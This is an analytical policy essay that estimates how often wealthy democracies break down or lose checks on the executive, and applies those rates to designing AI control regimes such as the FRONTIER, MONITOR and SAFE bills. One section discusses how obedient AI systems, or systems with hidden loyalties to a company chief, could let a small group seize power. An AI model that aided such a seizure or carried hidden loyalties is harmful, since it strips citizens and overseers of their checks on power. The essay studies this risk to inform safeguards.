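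South Korea's scores then improved, and V-Dem lists it among the few countries that became significantly more democratic between 2024 and 2025. The country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index reached 0.74, level with Canada and Spain, and it counts as a liberal democracy in V-Dem's data. Its score on the Electoral Democracy Index has risen by between 0.075 and 0.1 from its recent low, just short of what Nord and colleagues require for a recovery.

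By this measure, South Korea's previous decline ended in 2023, so the country was not getting worse in the year its president tried to rule by force. A forecaster watching only the trend would have had little warning.

The attempt also matters because South Korea is far richer than Hungary, which, at $26,000 per head, is the richest democracy on record to have broken down from within. Had Yoon succeeded, a sudden takeover would have occurred in a country where survival models implied very little risk. A count of breakdowns records the attempt as a zero, which loses information because the outcome depended partly on how many legislators could reach the chamber that night. A forecaster who thinks the attempt had a one-in-five chance of success might reasonably add a fifth of a breakdown to the count for rich democracies.

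On the other hand, the safeguards worked quickly and in the right order. The legislature had a clear power that took effect at once, without waiting for a court, and the court then removed the president permanently. The equivalent for an AI control regime would be letting legislators suspend its authority within hours. Without that safeguard, a president who could order data centres to shut down during an emergency might use the regime to stop his opponents from organizing.

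### Why Israel does not support a clear reading

Israel has been rich and democratic long enough to count as a wealthy, established democracy, and V-Dem stopped classifying it as a liberal democracy in its data for 2023. That year, Benjamin Netanyahu's government passed a law limiting the Supreme Court's power to overturn government decisions it considered unreasonable. The court struck the law down in January 2024.

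Israel is not on the list of declining countries. Its Liberal Democracy Index was 0.59 in 2025, and V-Dem does not mark the change since 2015 as significant. Its liberal component, at 0.85, is the same as Slovenia's. The scores also leave out much of what critics of Israeli democracy object to, because V-Dem rates the West Bank and Gaza separately, at 0.11 and 0.06. Israel is best left out of the count of declines for now, as an old democracy under strain whose courts have so far resisted.

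### What these cases add to the base rate

The nine European countries, counting Poland, have had one decline each, and South Korea has had two. Only Hungary's has ended in breakdown.

| Group | Declines | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Rich democracies in Europe, and South Korea | 11 | 1 |
| Those with at least 40 years of democracy (Greece, Italy, United Kingdom) | 3 | 0 |
| The same three countries plus the United States, which has declined twice | 5 | 0 |

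Greece had been democratic for about 46 years when its decline began, Italy for 76 and Britain for more than 90. South Korea narrowly misses the age requirement because its democracy dates from the late 1980s.

So wealthy established democracies begin to decline more often than the data up to 2020 suggested. Those data gave one new decline in a hypothetical 520 country-years, or 0.2 percent a year. If about 25 countries have met the definition in the five years since, the total is now roughly 645 country-years with five declines, which is 0.8 percent a year. The 95 percent upper bound is 1.6 percent. (The two counts use different definitions of decline, so some of the increase may come from the change of method.)

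It is harder to say how many of these declines will end in breakdown, because four of the five are still under way. The best available guide is the wider group of rich democracies of any age, in which five declines have reached an outcome. One of the five ended in breakdown, in Hungary, while those in Poland, South Korea (twice) and the United States (its first decline) did not. Adding Mauritius as a flagged breakdown makes the share two in six. Multiplying 0.8 percent by these shares gives an annual risk of breakdown of about 0.16 to 0.26 percent, slightly above the earlier estimate of 0.15 percent.

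Most of the countries behind those shares were young democracies, so the calculation may overstate the danger to old ones. It could also understate that danger, because four of the five declines in old democracies began between 2020 and 2024. Counting only the years since 2020 raises the rate at which declines begin to about 2.7 percent a year and the risk of breakdown to between 0.5 and 0.9 percent. Choosing the worst few years after seeing the data is bound to exaggerate the long-run rate. But the rate since 2020 would be the better guide if rich democracies have entered a more dangerous period, and six years of data are too few to rule that out.

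## Turning an annual risk into a risk over decades

If a democracy's annual risk of breakdown is *h*, it survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and *T* years in a row with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance that it breaks down at least once in *T* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

| Annual risk | Over 30 years | Over 50 years | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.2% | 2.0% | Treisman's Polity model for the United States in 2018 |
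| 0.2% | 5.8% | 9.5% | The near-empty record of failures among wealthy established democracies |
| 0.6% | 16.5% | 26% | A looser count that includes Hungary, Venezuela and Mauritius, or the pace of new declines since 2020 |
| 1% | 26% | 39% | A rich democracy already in steep decline, if the decline never ended |
| 2% | 45% | 64% | The recent failure rate of all democracies on V-Dem's measure, or a return of the interwar years |

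Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years approximates the total risk when the annual risk is small, but overestimates it when the annual risk is large, because it keeps adding risk for countries whose democracies have already broken down. For example, it would turn 2 percent a year into 60 percent over 30 years.

The bottom row is the hardest to justify. Treisman counted 40 failures between 2000 and 2018 on V-Dem's measure and 22 on Polity's. If there were some 95 democracies at a time, those counts imply rates of about 2.2 and 1.2 percent a year. Most of the failures were in poor countries or young democracies. Applying 2 percent to Denmark means assuming that wealth and age have stopped protecting democracies, or that a bad era would raise the risk in rich countries as much as in poor ones.

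### Combining rival models

A forecaster who cannot choose between two rows should project each one separately, then average the results, weighting each by how credible its model is. Suppose one model puts the risk at 0.05 percent a year and gets 80 percent of the weight, while another puts it at 2 percent a year and gets the other 20 percent.

| Model | Weight | 30-year risk | Contribution to the total |
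|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% a year | 80% | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| 2% a year | 20% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| Combined | 100% | | 10.3% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the combined risk comes from the model that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Doubling the reassuring estimate to 0.1 percent would raise the total only to 11.5 percent, while halving the weight on the gloomy model would cut it to 5.9 percent. Debating how much weight the gloomy model deserves is therefore more useful than refining the reassuring one.

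Averaging the annual rates before calculating the risk over decades gives too high a figure. The average is 0.44 percent a year, which comes to 12.4 percent over 30 years. But the forecaster is unsure which of two lasting conditions the country is in, and each year without a breakdown is evidence that it is in the safer one. After 30 such years, the weight on the gloomy model should have fallen from 20 to 12 percent, and the average annual risk from 0.44 to 0.29 percent. Averaging first ignores this and holds the annual risk at 0.44 percent throughout. The error grows with time. Over 50 years, averaging first gives a risk of 19.8 percent, compared with 14.7 percent when the weights are updated.

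Survival probabilities compound in the same way as the discount factors economists use. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value costs and benefits centuries away when nobody knows the future interest rate. He showed that one should average the compounded discount factors, not the rates, and that the effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest one considered possible. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same rule to an unknown hazard, the constant chance per unit of time that a promised reward never arrives.

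The rule applies only when the uncertainty is about something that persists. If each year had an independent 20 percent chance of being dangerous, 12.4 percent would be correct. Averaging the rates is also correct for the next period alone. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting study, multiplies a country's monthly hazard by the probability that the country is at risk at all. Extending that product over decades without updating the probability would repeat the error.

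The weights themselves are harder to justify than the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the point that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In the paper's example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. The paper cites a study of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11 percent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription.

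Treisman's Polity estimate for the United States gives a 30-year risk of 1.2 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is unsound, and the true risk in that case is 1 percent a year, the total 30-year risk rises to 3.7 percent. An estimate this close to zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed model might just as easily overstate the danger as understate it.

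A second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. The reassuring estimates of breakdown rely on much the same history. Their agreement therefore makes a calculation error less likely, but it is much weaker evidence that this history is still a good guide.

### Passing through autocracy and being in it

The formula gives the chance that a country *ever* breaks down within the period. The chance that it is an autocracy at a particular date is lower, because some countries will have recovered by then. If an autocracy has a constant chance *r* of returning to democracy each year, the chance of finding the country under autocracy in year *T* is

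*h* / (*h* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *h* − *r*)^*T*]

If the risk of breakdown is 0.5 percent a year and the chance of recovery is 10 percent a year, a democracy has a 14 percent chance of breaking down at least once by year 30, but only a 4.6 percent chance of being an autocracy in that year. The chance of at least one breakdown rises to 22 percent by year 50, while the chance of being an autocracy in a given year levels off just below 5 percent.

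The "ever" figure matters for the inheritance risk because that risk includes temporary control. Checking the country only in year 30 could easily miss temporary control that had already ended. In their study of reversals, Nord and colleagues found 44 cases since 1900 in which a decline that began in a democracy later turned around, and in 39 of them democracy broke down first.

The "now" figure is useful for questions about a particular date, such as whether a treaty partner will be a democracy when the treaty comes up for renewal. Some harms, such as the collection of data on opponents, build up for as long as an autocrat holds office. For those, one can add up the "now" figures for every year. In this example, the sum is about one year of autocracy over 30 years, averaged over all possible outcomes, or a little over seven years on average if a breakdown happens.

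The "now" figure depends heavily on the speed of recovery, and 10 percent a year may be too fast. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) estimates the yearly probability of moving between each pair of Polity's 21 scores, using data from 1800 to 2018. It calculates from these probabilities that a full democracy takes 337 years on average to become an autocracy for the first time, and that a full autocracy takes 84 years to become a democracy. These times correspond to rough annual rates of 0.3 and 1.2 percent. Recovery at 1.2 percent a year would raise the chance of being under autocracy in year 30 from 4.6 to about 12 percent, close to the "ever" figure.

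That is probably too pessimistic for a rich democracy that has just fallen. Klimm's 84 years start from the bottom of the scale, whereas a country like Hungary falls just below the line and still has opposition parties and elections.

The chance of recovery probably isn't constant either, since in V-Dem's data recovery usually comes early or not at all. If half of all breakdowns are permanent and the other half have a 20 percent chance of ending each year, the chance of being under autocracy in year 30 is about 8 percent. The "ever" figure is 14 percent whatever we assume about recovery, so it is the safer basis for planning.

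### Power held in several countries

Suppose five democracies share an AI control regime, and each has a 0.2 percent annual risk of breaking down, which gives a 30-year risk *p* of 5.8 percent. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that at least one democracy breaks down in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, and the chance that all five do is *p*^5.

Independence is a poor assumption. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of a bad era during the 30 years. Each country has a 40 percent chance of breaking down if the bad era comes, and about a 2 percent chance if it does not. Each country's overall risk is still 5.8 percent, but the joint risks are very different.

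| Breakdowns at some time in 30 years | If independent | With a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 26% | 18% |
| Three or more | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| All five | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Shared shocks make failures more likely to happen together. This lowers the chance of at least one failure, but it raises the chance of losing a majority about 18-fold and the chance of losing all five about 1,500-fold. An estimate of one in a million reached by multiplying five small risks together therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the risks are independent.

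Which row applies depends on who can use the regime's powers. If each government can act alone against AI systems on its own territory, the risk of misuse is the one in the first row, the chance that at least one founder breaks down, and every new member adds to it. If action needs three votes out of five, autocrats can misuse the powers without a democracy's vote only after three members have broken down. Requiring all five to agree makes misuse much less likely still, but it also lets a single autocrat block action against a dangerous system, and the first row then gives the risk of that happening.

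The clearest evidence of shared shocks comes from war. Treisman lists 14 democracies that have ended through invasion since 1877, and the datasets he used date seven of those endings to between 1938 and 1940. All seven fell to Germany. Klimm models countries as independent of one another but acknowledges that this leaves out "domino" effects like the failures of the 1930s.

Recent declines are weaker evidence of a common cause. According to Democracy Without Borders, the ten countries that V-Dem newly classed as declining in 2025 included six rich democracies: the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia and Croatia. These six began to decline at different times, and they appear together partly because they passed V-Dem's threshold in the same year.

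### Errors that distort the projection

The formula assumes a constant annual rate, so it is easy to misapply when the risk is changing. For example, Bright Line Watch's experts gave a 35 percent chance that the United States will lack free and fair elections in 2032. The formula converts this to about 6.9 percent a year, which compounds to 88 percent over 30 years. But the experts were judging one dangerous period, with a particular president and election, and did not forecast the risk over 30 years.

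The remedy is to give each year its own risk, multiply the yearly chances of survival, and subtract the product from 1: 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_*T*). For example, a country in decline might have a risk of 1.25 percent a year for six years, then the normal 0.15 percent for 24 years. Its 30-year risk is about 11 percent. Holding the higher rate throughout would give 31 percent, and ignoring the decline would give 4 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk returns to normal in year seven.

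Studies disagree on whether a country's recent path affects its risk once we know its current score. Klimm found that a model using only the current score fitted the Polity data best. But his test penalizes complexity, and adding the previous year's score could require estimating up to 8,820 probabilities instead of 420, from only about 17,000 country-years. *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (2026) suggests that the path does matter. Its model, which tracks how damage spreads between institutions, predicted failures consistently better than the Cox model, a standard survival model, and better than simpler year-by-year hazard models on several indicators, though not all. It defines failure as an institution falling below a set level, which is milder than breakdown. Still, the result is a reason not to give a country in mid-decline the same risk as a stable one with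 the same score.

Forecasts that wrongly assume a constant rate usually keep missing in the same direction. Treisman's simple V-Dem model may be an example, since it predicted fewer than half of the breakdowns after 1999.

Another error is to choose the threshold for failure after seeing the cases. This could easily happen with the United States, because Staffan Lindberg's verdict of electoral autocracy, in Michigan Public's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026), conflicts with V-Dem's own classification, in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026). A forecaster who picks the verdict that matches their mood can count either one failure or none among rich, old democracies. With 1,400 country-years, counting that one case raises the upper bound on the 30-year risk from about 6 to about 10 percent. The warning signs are a result that changes sharply when the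 threshold moves slightly, or a threshold that only just excludes the most inconvenient case.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites also have a problem with loosely worded questions. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), a forum post, collected odds from 8 October 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030 and a 3 percent chance that Trump would hold power beyond 2028. On Manifold, which uses play money, the chance that Trump's second term would be "the end of Democracy as we know it" stood at 48 percent. These questions describe different events, only some of which resemble breakdown.

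Commenters on the post added that markets misprice unlikely events that are years away. If a contract costs 5 cents and the true probability is 1 percent, a trader who bets against the event ties up 95 cents for four years to earn 5 cents, a return of about 1.3 percent a year. Traders can earn more in a savings account, so the price stays too high.

Double counting is harder to spot because each step looks reasonable. Treisman's model already includes the country's latest democracy score, so raising its estimate because that score has fallen counts the decline twice. Someone who thinks the model understates the effect of a decline should replace that part of it or give more weight to a rival model, rather than adjust the estimate again.

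Sources that report on the same events should not be treated as independent either. Bright Line Watch's experts and V-Dem's both marked the United States down sharply in 2025, and forecasters on Metaculus read the same news. If the risk is 5 percent and one such source would justify doubling the odds, the risk rises to 9.5 percent. Treating three of them as independent doubles the odds three times and raises the risk to 30 percent. Writing down the event behind each adjustment helps catch this double counting. If the dismissal of the inspectors general appears three times, two of the adjustments should be removed.

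## Choosing the risk to assume for an AI control regime

Most current American proposals for controlling advanced AI would give the main powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

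A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

Some proposals cover more than one country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. Much of the agreement is about verification because the members would not trust one another.

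The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general argument for such institutions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that technology may one day make it easy for small groups, or tempting for states, to devastate civilization. The world might then be safe only with extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom accepted that both could entrench a tyranny and offered his argument as one consideration to weigh against that danger.

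The proposals also differ in how long the powers would last. In the July version of FRONTIER, set out in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary's emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days, but the regulator continues. An earlier draft bill authorized funding for the testing centre only for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. That is a weak limit, since Congress often keeps funding agencies after their authorization runs out. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, so someone would have to judge when that condition was met. Bostrom's institutions would have to last as long as the dangerous technology existed.

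The United States already has part of a control regime without a statute. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. American legislators are therefore partly choosing between powers with written limits and powers that rest on the president's own authority.

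### Which event to count

In the United States, the law no longer protects a regulator of this kind from presidential control. The June ruling ended commissioners' protection from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the six-to-three majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him.

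According to the court, an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house or sues in federal court. An AI licensing body would almost certainly do all three. The court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI regulator would have no such tradition.

Designers could plan around any of three events, and the choice makes a large difference to the risk.

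| Event | Likelihood in a wealthy established democracy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The head of government can direct the regulator | Certain from the first day in the United States | Includes every normal presidency |
| Legislature and courts no longer reliably restrain the government, whether or not elections stay free | About 0.3% a year | Hard to date, with very few past cases |
| Democratic breakdown | About 0.15% a year | Misses governments that escape supervision but could still lose an election |

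The event that best matches the inheritance risk is the legislature and courts ceasing to restrain the executive, since a government can misuse the regime's powers while elections are still free. Presidential control of the regulator is too common to be a useful measure by itself, because it would include presidents who direct the regulator lawfully and obey the courts.

The 0.3 percent figure is rough. There were five declines in about 645 country-years of wealthy established democracy, and the current American one is the only case in which a government has come close to escaping its checks. Even in that case, courts blocked many of the president's actions, and voters later gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

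Counting this as a full case adds about 0.16 percentage points to the 0.15 percent annual risk of breakdown, and counting it as half a case adds about 0.08. The total is 0.23 to 0.31 percent a year, and a cautious designer would use the top of that range. The added risk is estimated from a single case, and its 95 percent upper bound is 0.7 percent a year, so the true total could be well above 0.3 percent.

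### How AI might change the historical rate

Every rate given so far comes from a time when anyone seizing power, or keeping it illegally, needed many soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems could do enough of these people's work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could seize or keep power with far less help.

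South Korea shows how much refusal can matter. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol from office, it said the National Assembly could vote quickly against martial law partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively. Machines that followed the same orders promptly might have kept the legislators out of the Assembly.

The argument holds only if AI systems are capable and numerous enough to replace people in the relevant jobs, including physical ones, and if they comply. Nobody can yet measure either condition. Developers could train the systems to refuse unlawful orders, which might make them harder to corrupt than human officials. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules to this effect, along with audits for hidden loyalties. They worry most about systems that answer to a few leaders.

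A control regime could also raise the risk by making power more valuable. Przeworski and Limongi suggested that rich democracies may be safe partly because the extra income from seizing power means less to people who are already well off. Control over the most important technology in the economy might be worth much more than that income. A government could use it to decide which companies survive, which of its opponents have access to capable systems, and which capabilities only the security services have. An incumbent who would lose this control at the next election has a stronger motive to avoid losing.

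How much more valuable depends on the regulator's powers. A regulator that can only halt a model gives whoever controls it less than one that runs models itself. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that a Senate bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI leaves open even nationalization as a way to manage superintelligence. A president who inherited nationalized AI would be able to run the systems as well as stop them.

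Supporters of a control regime can reasonably reply that it may prevent others from seizing power. The small group in Davidson and colleagues' argument could be the leaders of an AI company or a faction in the armed forces. Without outside inspection, it might go unnoticed if a company built systems loyal to its chief executive. The evaluators that SAFE would place inside companies could look for such systems, and its human oversight requirements could keep in place some of the people who are able to refuse. A well-designed regime might therefore reduce the risk on balance.

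So the net effect could be to raise or lower the risk, and past frequencies don't measure it. The practical approach is to multiply the historical rate by several factors and see how much the answer changes. The table applies each factor to the rate in all 30 years.

| Annual rate before any AI effect | No change | Three times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Treisman's V-Dem estimate for the United States) | 2% | 6% | 19% |
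| 0.15% (breakdown in a wealthy established democracy) | 4% | 13% | 36% |
| 0.3% (loss of effective checks, including breakdown) | 9% | 24% | 60% |

Tripling the risk is a large effect, but in Treisman's Polity model a single past breakdown more than quadruples a country's risk. A tenfold increase would take a rich democracy from 0.15 to 1.5 percent a year, close to Brownlee and Miao's estimate for an average democracy with half the income. To cause that increase, AI would have to undo most of the protection that a democracy seems to gain as income rises from $10,000 to $20,000.

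The risk varies more across the columns, which assume different AI effects, than across the rows, which start from different historical estimates. Someone who accepts Treisman's very low estimate but expects AI to multiply the risk tenfold gets a higher figure than someone who starts at 0.3 percent and expects no AI effect. Further work on the history of democracies could narrow the gap between the rows, but it would do little to settle which column applies.

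### Low, middle and high assumptions

| Assumption | Inheritance risk over 30 years | Equivalent constant annual rate | What one must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.17% | Checks fail only when democracy itself breaks down, wealth keeps protecting against elected leaders, and AI has no net effect |
| Middle | 15% | 0.54% | Checks fail about twice as often as democracies break down, and AI probably changes little but might triple the risk or worse |
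| High | 35% | 1.4% | AI raises the risk of breakdown about tenfold, or AI triples it and the faster pace of decline since 2020 continues |

The middle figure comes from the 0.3 percent rate and a spread of beliefs about AI, with each case projected separately before averaging.

| Effect of AI | Weight | 30-year risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 8.6% | 6.0 points |
| Triples the risk | 25% | 23.8% | 5.9 points |
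| Raises it tenfold | 5% | 59.9% | 3.0 points |

The weights are guesses, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own. Changing them to 50, 35 and 15 percent raises the total from 15 to about 22 percent. Keeping the original weights but counting only breakdown, at 0.15 percent a year, lowers the total to 8 percent.

The low assumption of 5 percent is harder to defend than it looks, because a designer must both count only breakdown and be nearly certain that AI, a technology with no track record, will not change the risk. A designer who counts only breakdown but allows the same modest chance of an AI effect gets 8 percent. One who is sure that AI has no effect but also counts the loss of effective checks gets 9 percent.

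The high assumption is possible, but it relies on mechanisms that nobody has yet observed at the strength it requires. The evidence from rich democracies is fairly encouraging. The oldest ones survived the 1930s, South Korea defeated a sudden attempted takeover in one night, and American voters have just taken control of Congress from the party of a president who had weakened its oversight. Even a designer who assigns a 50 percent probability to the risk tripling and 30 percent to a tenfold increase gets an overall risk of 32 percent.

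For a wealthy, established democracy, a reasonable risk to assume is 10 to 25 percent over 30 years, with 15 percent as the default. Denmark belongs near the bottom of that range and the United States at the top. Doubling the earlier American estimate of 1.25 percent a year, to allow for the wider event, gives 2.5 percent a year for six years. If the rate then returns to 0.3 percent a year, and the same weights on AI's effect apply from that point, the 30-year risk is about 25 percent. The 35 percent figure is still useful as a stress test for powers that would be hard to take back, such as a permanent monitoring system in every data centre.

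### A break-even test

Whether a regime with a 15 percent inheritance risk is worth building also depends on what it prevents, how likely an unrestrained government is to misuse the regime, and how bad the misuse would be.

Let *i* be the inheritance risk, *m* the chance of serious misuse if inheritance happens, and *r* the harm of that misuse as a fraction of the harm of the catastrophe the regime is meant to prevent. If the regime lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*, it does more good than harm when

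*d* > *i* × *m* × *r*

If the inheritance risk is 15 percent, the chance of misuse is 30 percent and the harm is half as bad as the catastrophe, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.0225. So the regime must cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 2.25 percentage points.

These are percentage points, so the test is harder to pass when the starting risk is lower. If the chance of catastrophe over the 30 years would be 20 percent without the regime, the regime has to remove only about a ninth of that risk. At 3 percent, it has to remove three-quarters, and at 2 percent, even a regime that eliminated the risk would fail.

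| Inheritance risk | Required cut if misuse is half as harmful as the catastrophe | Required cut if misuse is equally harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |
| 15% | 2.25 points | 4.5 points |
| 25% | 3.75 points | 7.5 points |
| 35% | 5.25 points | 10.5 points |

The right-hand column matters if AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Past autocracies have ended because rulers died, lost wars or lost the support of people they needed. If AI removed some of those limits, *r* could be close to 1. Someone who holds the high assumption for that reason should probably raise *r* too.

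The simple test leaves out several factors, some of which lower the threshold while others raise it. An autocrat might build similar tools even without a control regime, so only the extra misuse should count against the regime. If half the misuse would have happened anyway, the threshold at 15 percent falls to about 1.1 points. This may well apply in the United States, where the president already exercises some of these powers without a statute.

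The test assumes that the regime does not change the chance of a breakdown. If the regime made power more worth seizing and so raised that chance by three percentage points, and a breakdown did a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe even without any misuse of AI, the threshold would rise by 0.3 points. A regime that prevented seizures of power would lower the threshold in a similar way. The test also ignores ordinary drawbacks, such as delays to useful systems, as well as abuses by governments that are still under democratic control.

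Because the two risks are multiplied, halving the chance of misuse helps exactly as much as halving the inheritance risk. Designers have far more influence over misuse, since they can't do much to make their country a safer democracy but can decide what a bad government would inherit.

### Design choices that depend on the number

Some safeguards are worth having even if the assumed risk is 5 percent, because they have few drawbacks. The July version of FRONTIER contains several. The Secretary must explain each emergency order in writing and, if the developer asks for a hearing, bear the burden of justifying the order there. A federal court can review the order, and Congress receives a copy. The order must also concern a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident, which makes it harder to use against an opponent's harmless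 chatbot.

Other safeguards weaken the regime, so whether to adopt them depends on the inheritance risk. Suppose that a renewal vote every two years would halve the chance that inherited powers are misused, from 30 to 15 percent, but that the powers might lapse while a dangerous system was running, which adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If misuse is half as harmful as the catastrophe, the vote's benefit is equivalent to cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 points at an inheritance risk of 5 percent, 1.1 points at 15 percent and 2.6 points at 35 percent. The benefit exceeds the added risk only when the inheritance risk is above about 6.7 percent, so the vote is a mistake under the lowest assumption and worthwhile under the other two.

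| Design choice | At 5% | At 15% | At 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of mandate | Ten years or more | Four years at most | Two years |
| Renewal | Simple majority | Majority that includes some of the opposition | As at 15%, with a separate vote on each power |
| Response to democratic decline | Review by the legislature | Emergency orders lapse within days unless the legislature approves them | Broad powers end automatically |
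| Powers worth granting | Licensing, monitoring and halting | Halting, with narrow licensing and monitoring | Short emergency halts only |

These entries are judgments, and a designer with a very high estimate of catastrophe risk could accept broader powers in every column.

#### Length of mandate and renewal votes

A short mandate gives legislators regular chances to end the AI control regime, but it doesn't reduce the inheritance risk if they renew it automatically. Nord and Lindberg found that successful recoveries typically halt democratic decline within four years, so a ten-year mandate could easily span the whole period in which intervention works best.

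American law provides another reason for expiry dates. Under *Slaughter*, Congress can still take back powers it has delegated. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in his concurrence that a president would probably veto the attempt. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even the Democrats' historic victory in November left them about 30 representatives and 11 senators short.

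If the powers expire by default, either chamber can end them by doing nothing. Renewal would come due every two years, a few months after a new Congress meets. A compliant majority would presumably have renewed the powers in 2025, but the next Congress could refuse in 2027. Under an open-ended law, the president would keep them until at least January 2029.

The size of the majority required for renewal also matters. A three-fifths rule would require most governments to win some opposition votes. It might have restrained Law and Justice in Poland, but not Fidesz in Hungary, which had two-thirds of the seats. In the United States, a later Congress could repeal such a rule by ordinary legislation, so it would be only as strong as the Senate rules that let a minority block bills.

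#### Who has to agree

The Congressional Research Service identifies other limits that appear to survive *Slaughter*. Congress could require Senate approval for appointments, a minimum number of members before an agency acts, or a supermajority vote. Most multimember agencies divide their seats between the parties, so a supermajority rule would require the consent of at least one member of the other party.

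None of these voting rules can help if one cabinet secretary holds the power, as in the FRONTIER and SAFE proposals. A commission could use them, but the president could still dismiss its members. The required share of votes should therefore be calculated from all seats, including empty ones. Then a president who fired the opposition's members would leave the agency unable to act, rather than gain control of it. But an agency that can't act can't stop a dangerous model, so this choice too makes more sense if the assumed risk is 15 or 35 percent than if it is 5 percent.

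State law gives some protection against both problems, because states that keep their own rules can still act if a federal regulator stops working or works only for the president. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE outline "a floor – not a ceiling" for state rules. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred new state rules in several areas, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

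#### Triggers tied to democratic decline

A law could suspend an AI control regime's powers when the country's democracy score falls below a set level. This would work badly, even though it sounds objective. V-Dem published its 2025 scores more than a year after Trump returned to office. Its Electoral Democracy Index for the United States fell by about 0.1, almost exactly the amount that defines a decline episode, so a revision of 0.01 could have decided whether the trigger applied. If declines in old, rich democracies end in breakdown as often as those in other rich democracies have, between two-thirds and four-fifths of suspensions would also be false alarms, in countries that were going to recover.

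Specific events make better triggers because people can observe them at once. Examples include a government disobeying a final court order, postponing a national election or refusing to seat elected legislators. The consequence should also be mild enough that a mistaken trigger does little harm. For example, emergency orders might lapse after a few days unless the legislature approved them, while routine safety testing continued.

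South Korea's legislature could end martial law by a simple vote, but the United States cannot copy this directly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not cancel an executive decision by a vote that never goes to the president for signature. An American law would instead have to make an order expire unless Congress passed a law to continue it.

Partner governments could apply a trigger more credibly than a government could apply one to itself. In a regime shared by several democracies, the others could suspend the vote of a member that stopped obeying its courts, which would help most if action already required several votes. Such a trigger would achieve little in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, because China, one of its two leaders, holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An undemocratic government would therefore share the leadership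 from the first day. The designers would do better to ask what each government could do alone with the information and equipment that verification requires.

#### Powers that lapse

FRONTIER's time limits would restrain a government that still obeyed the courts. The Secretary can renew a 90-day order only by making a new finding of danger, and a judge can examine each finding. But because the Secretary makes the finding, a government that ignored judges could renew the same order every 90 days for years.

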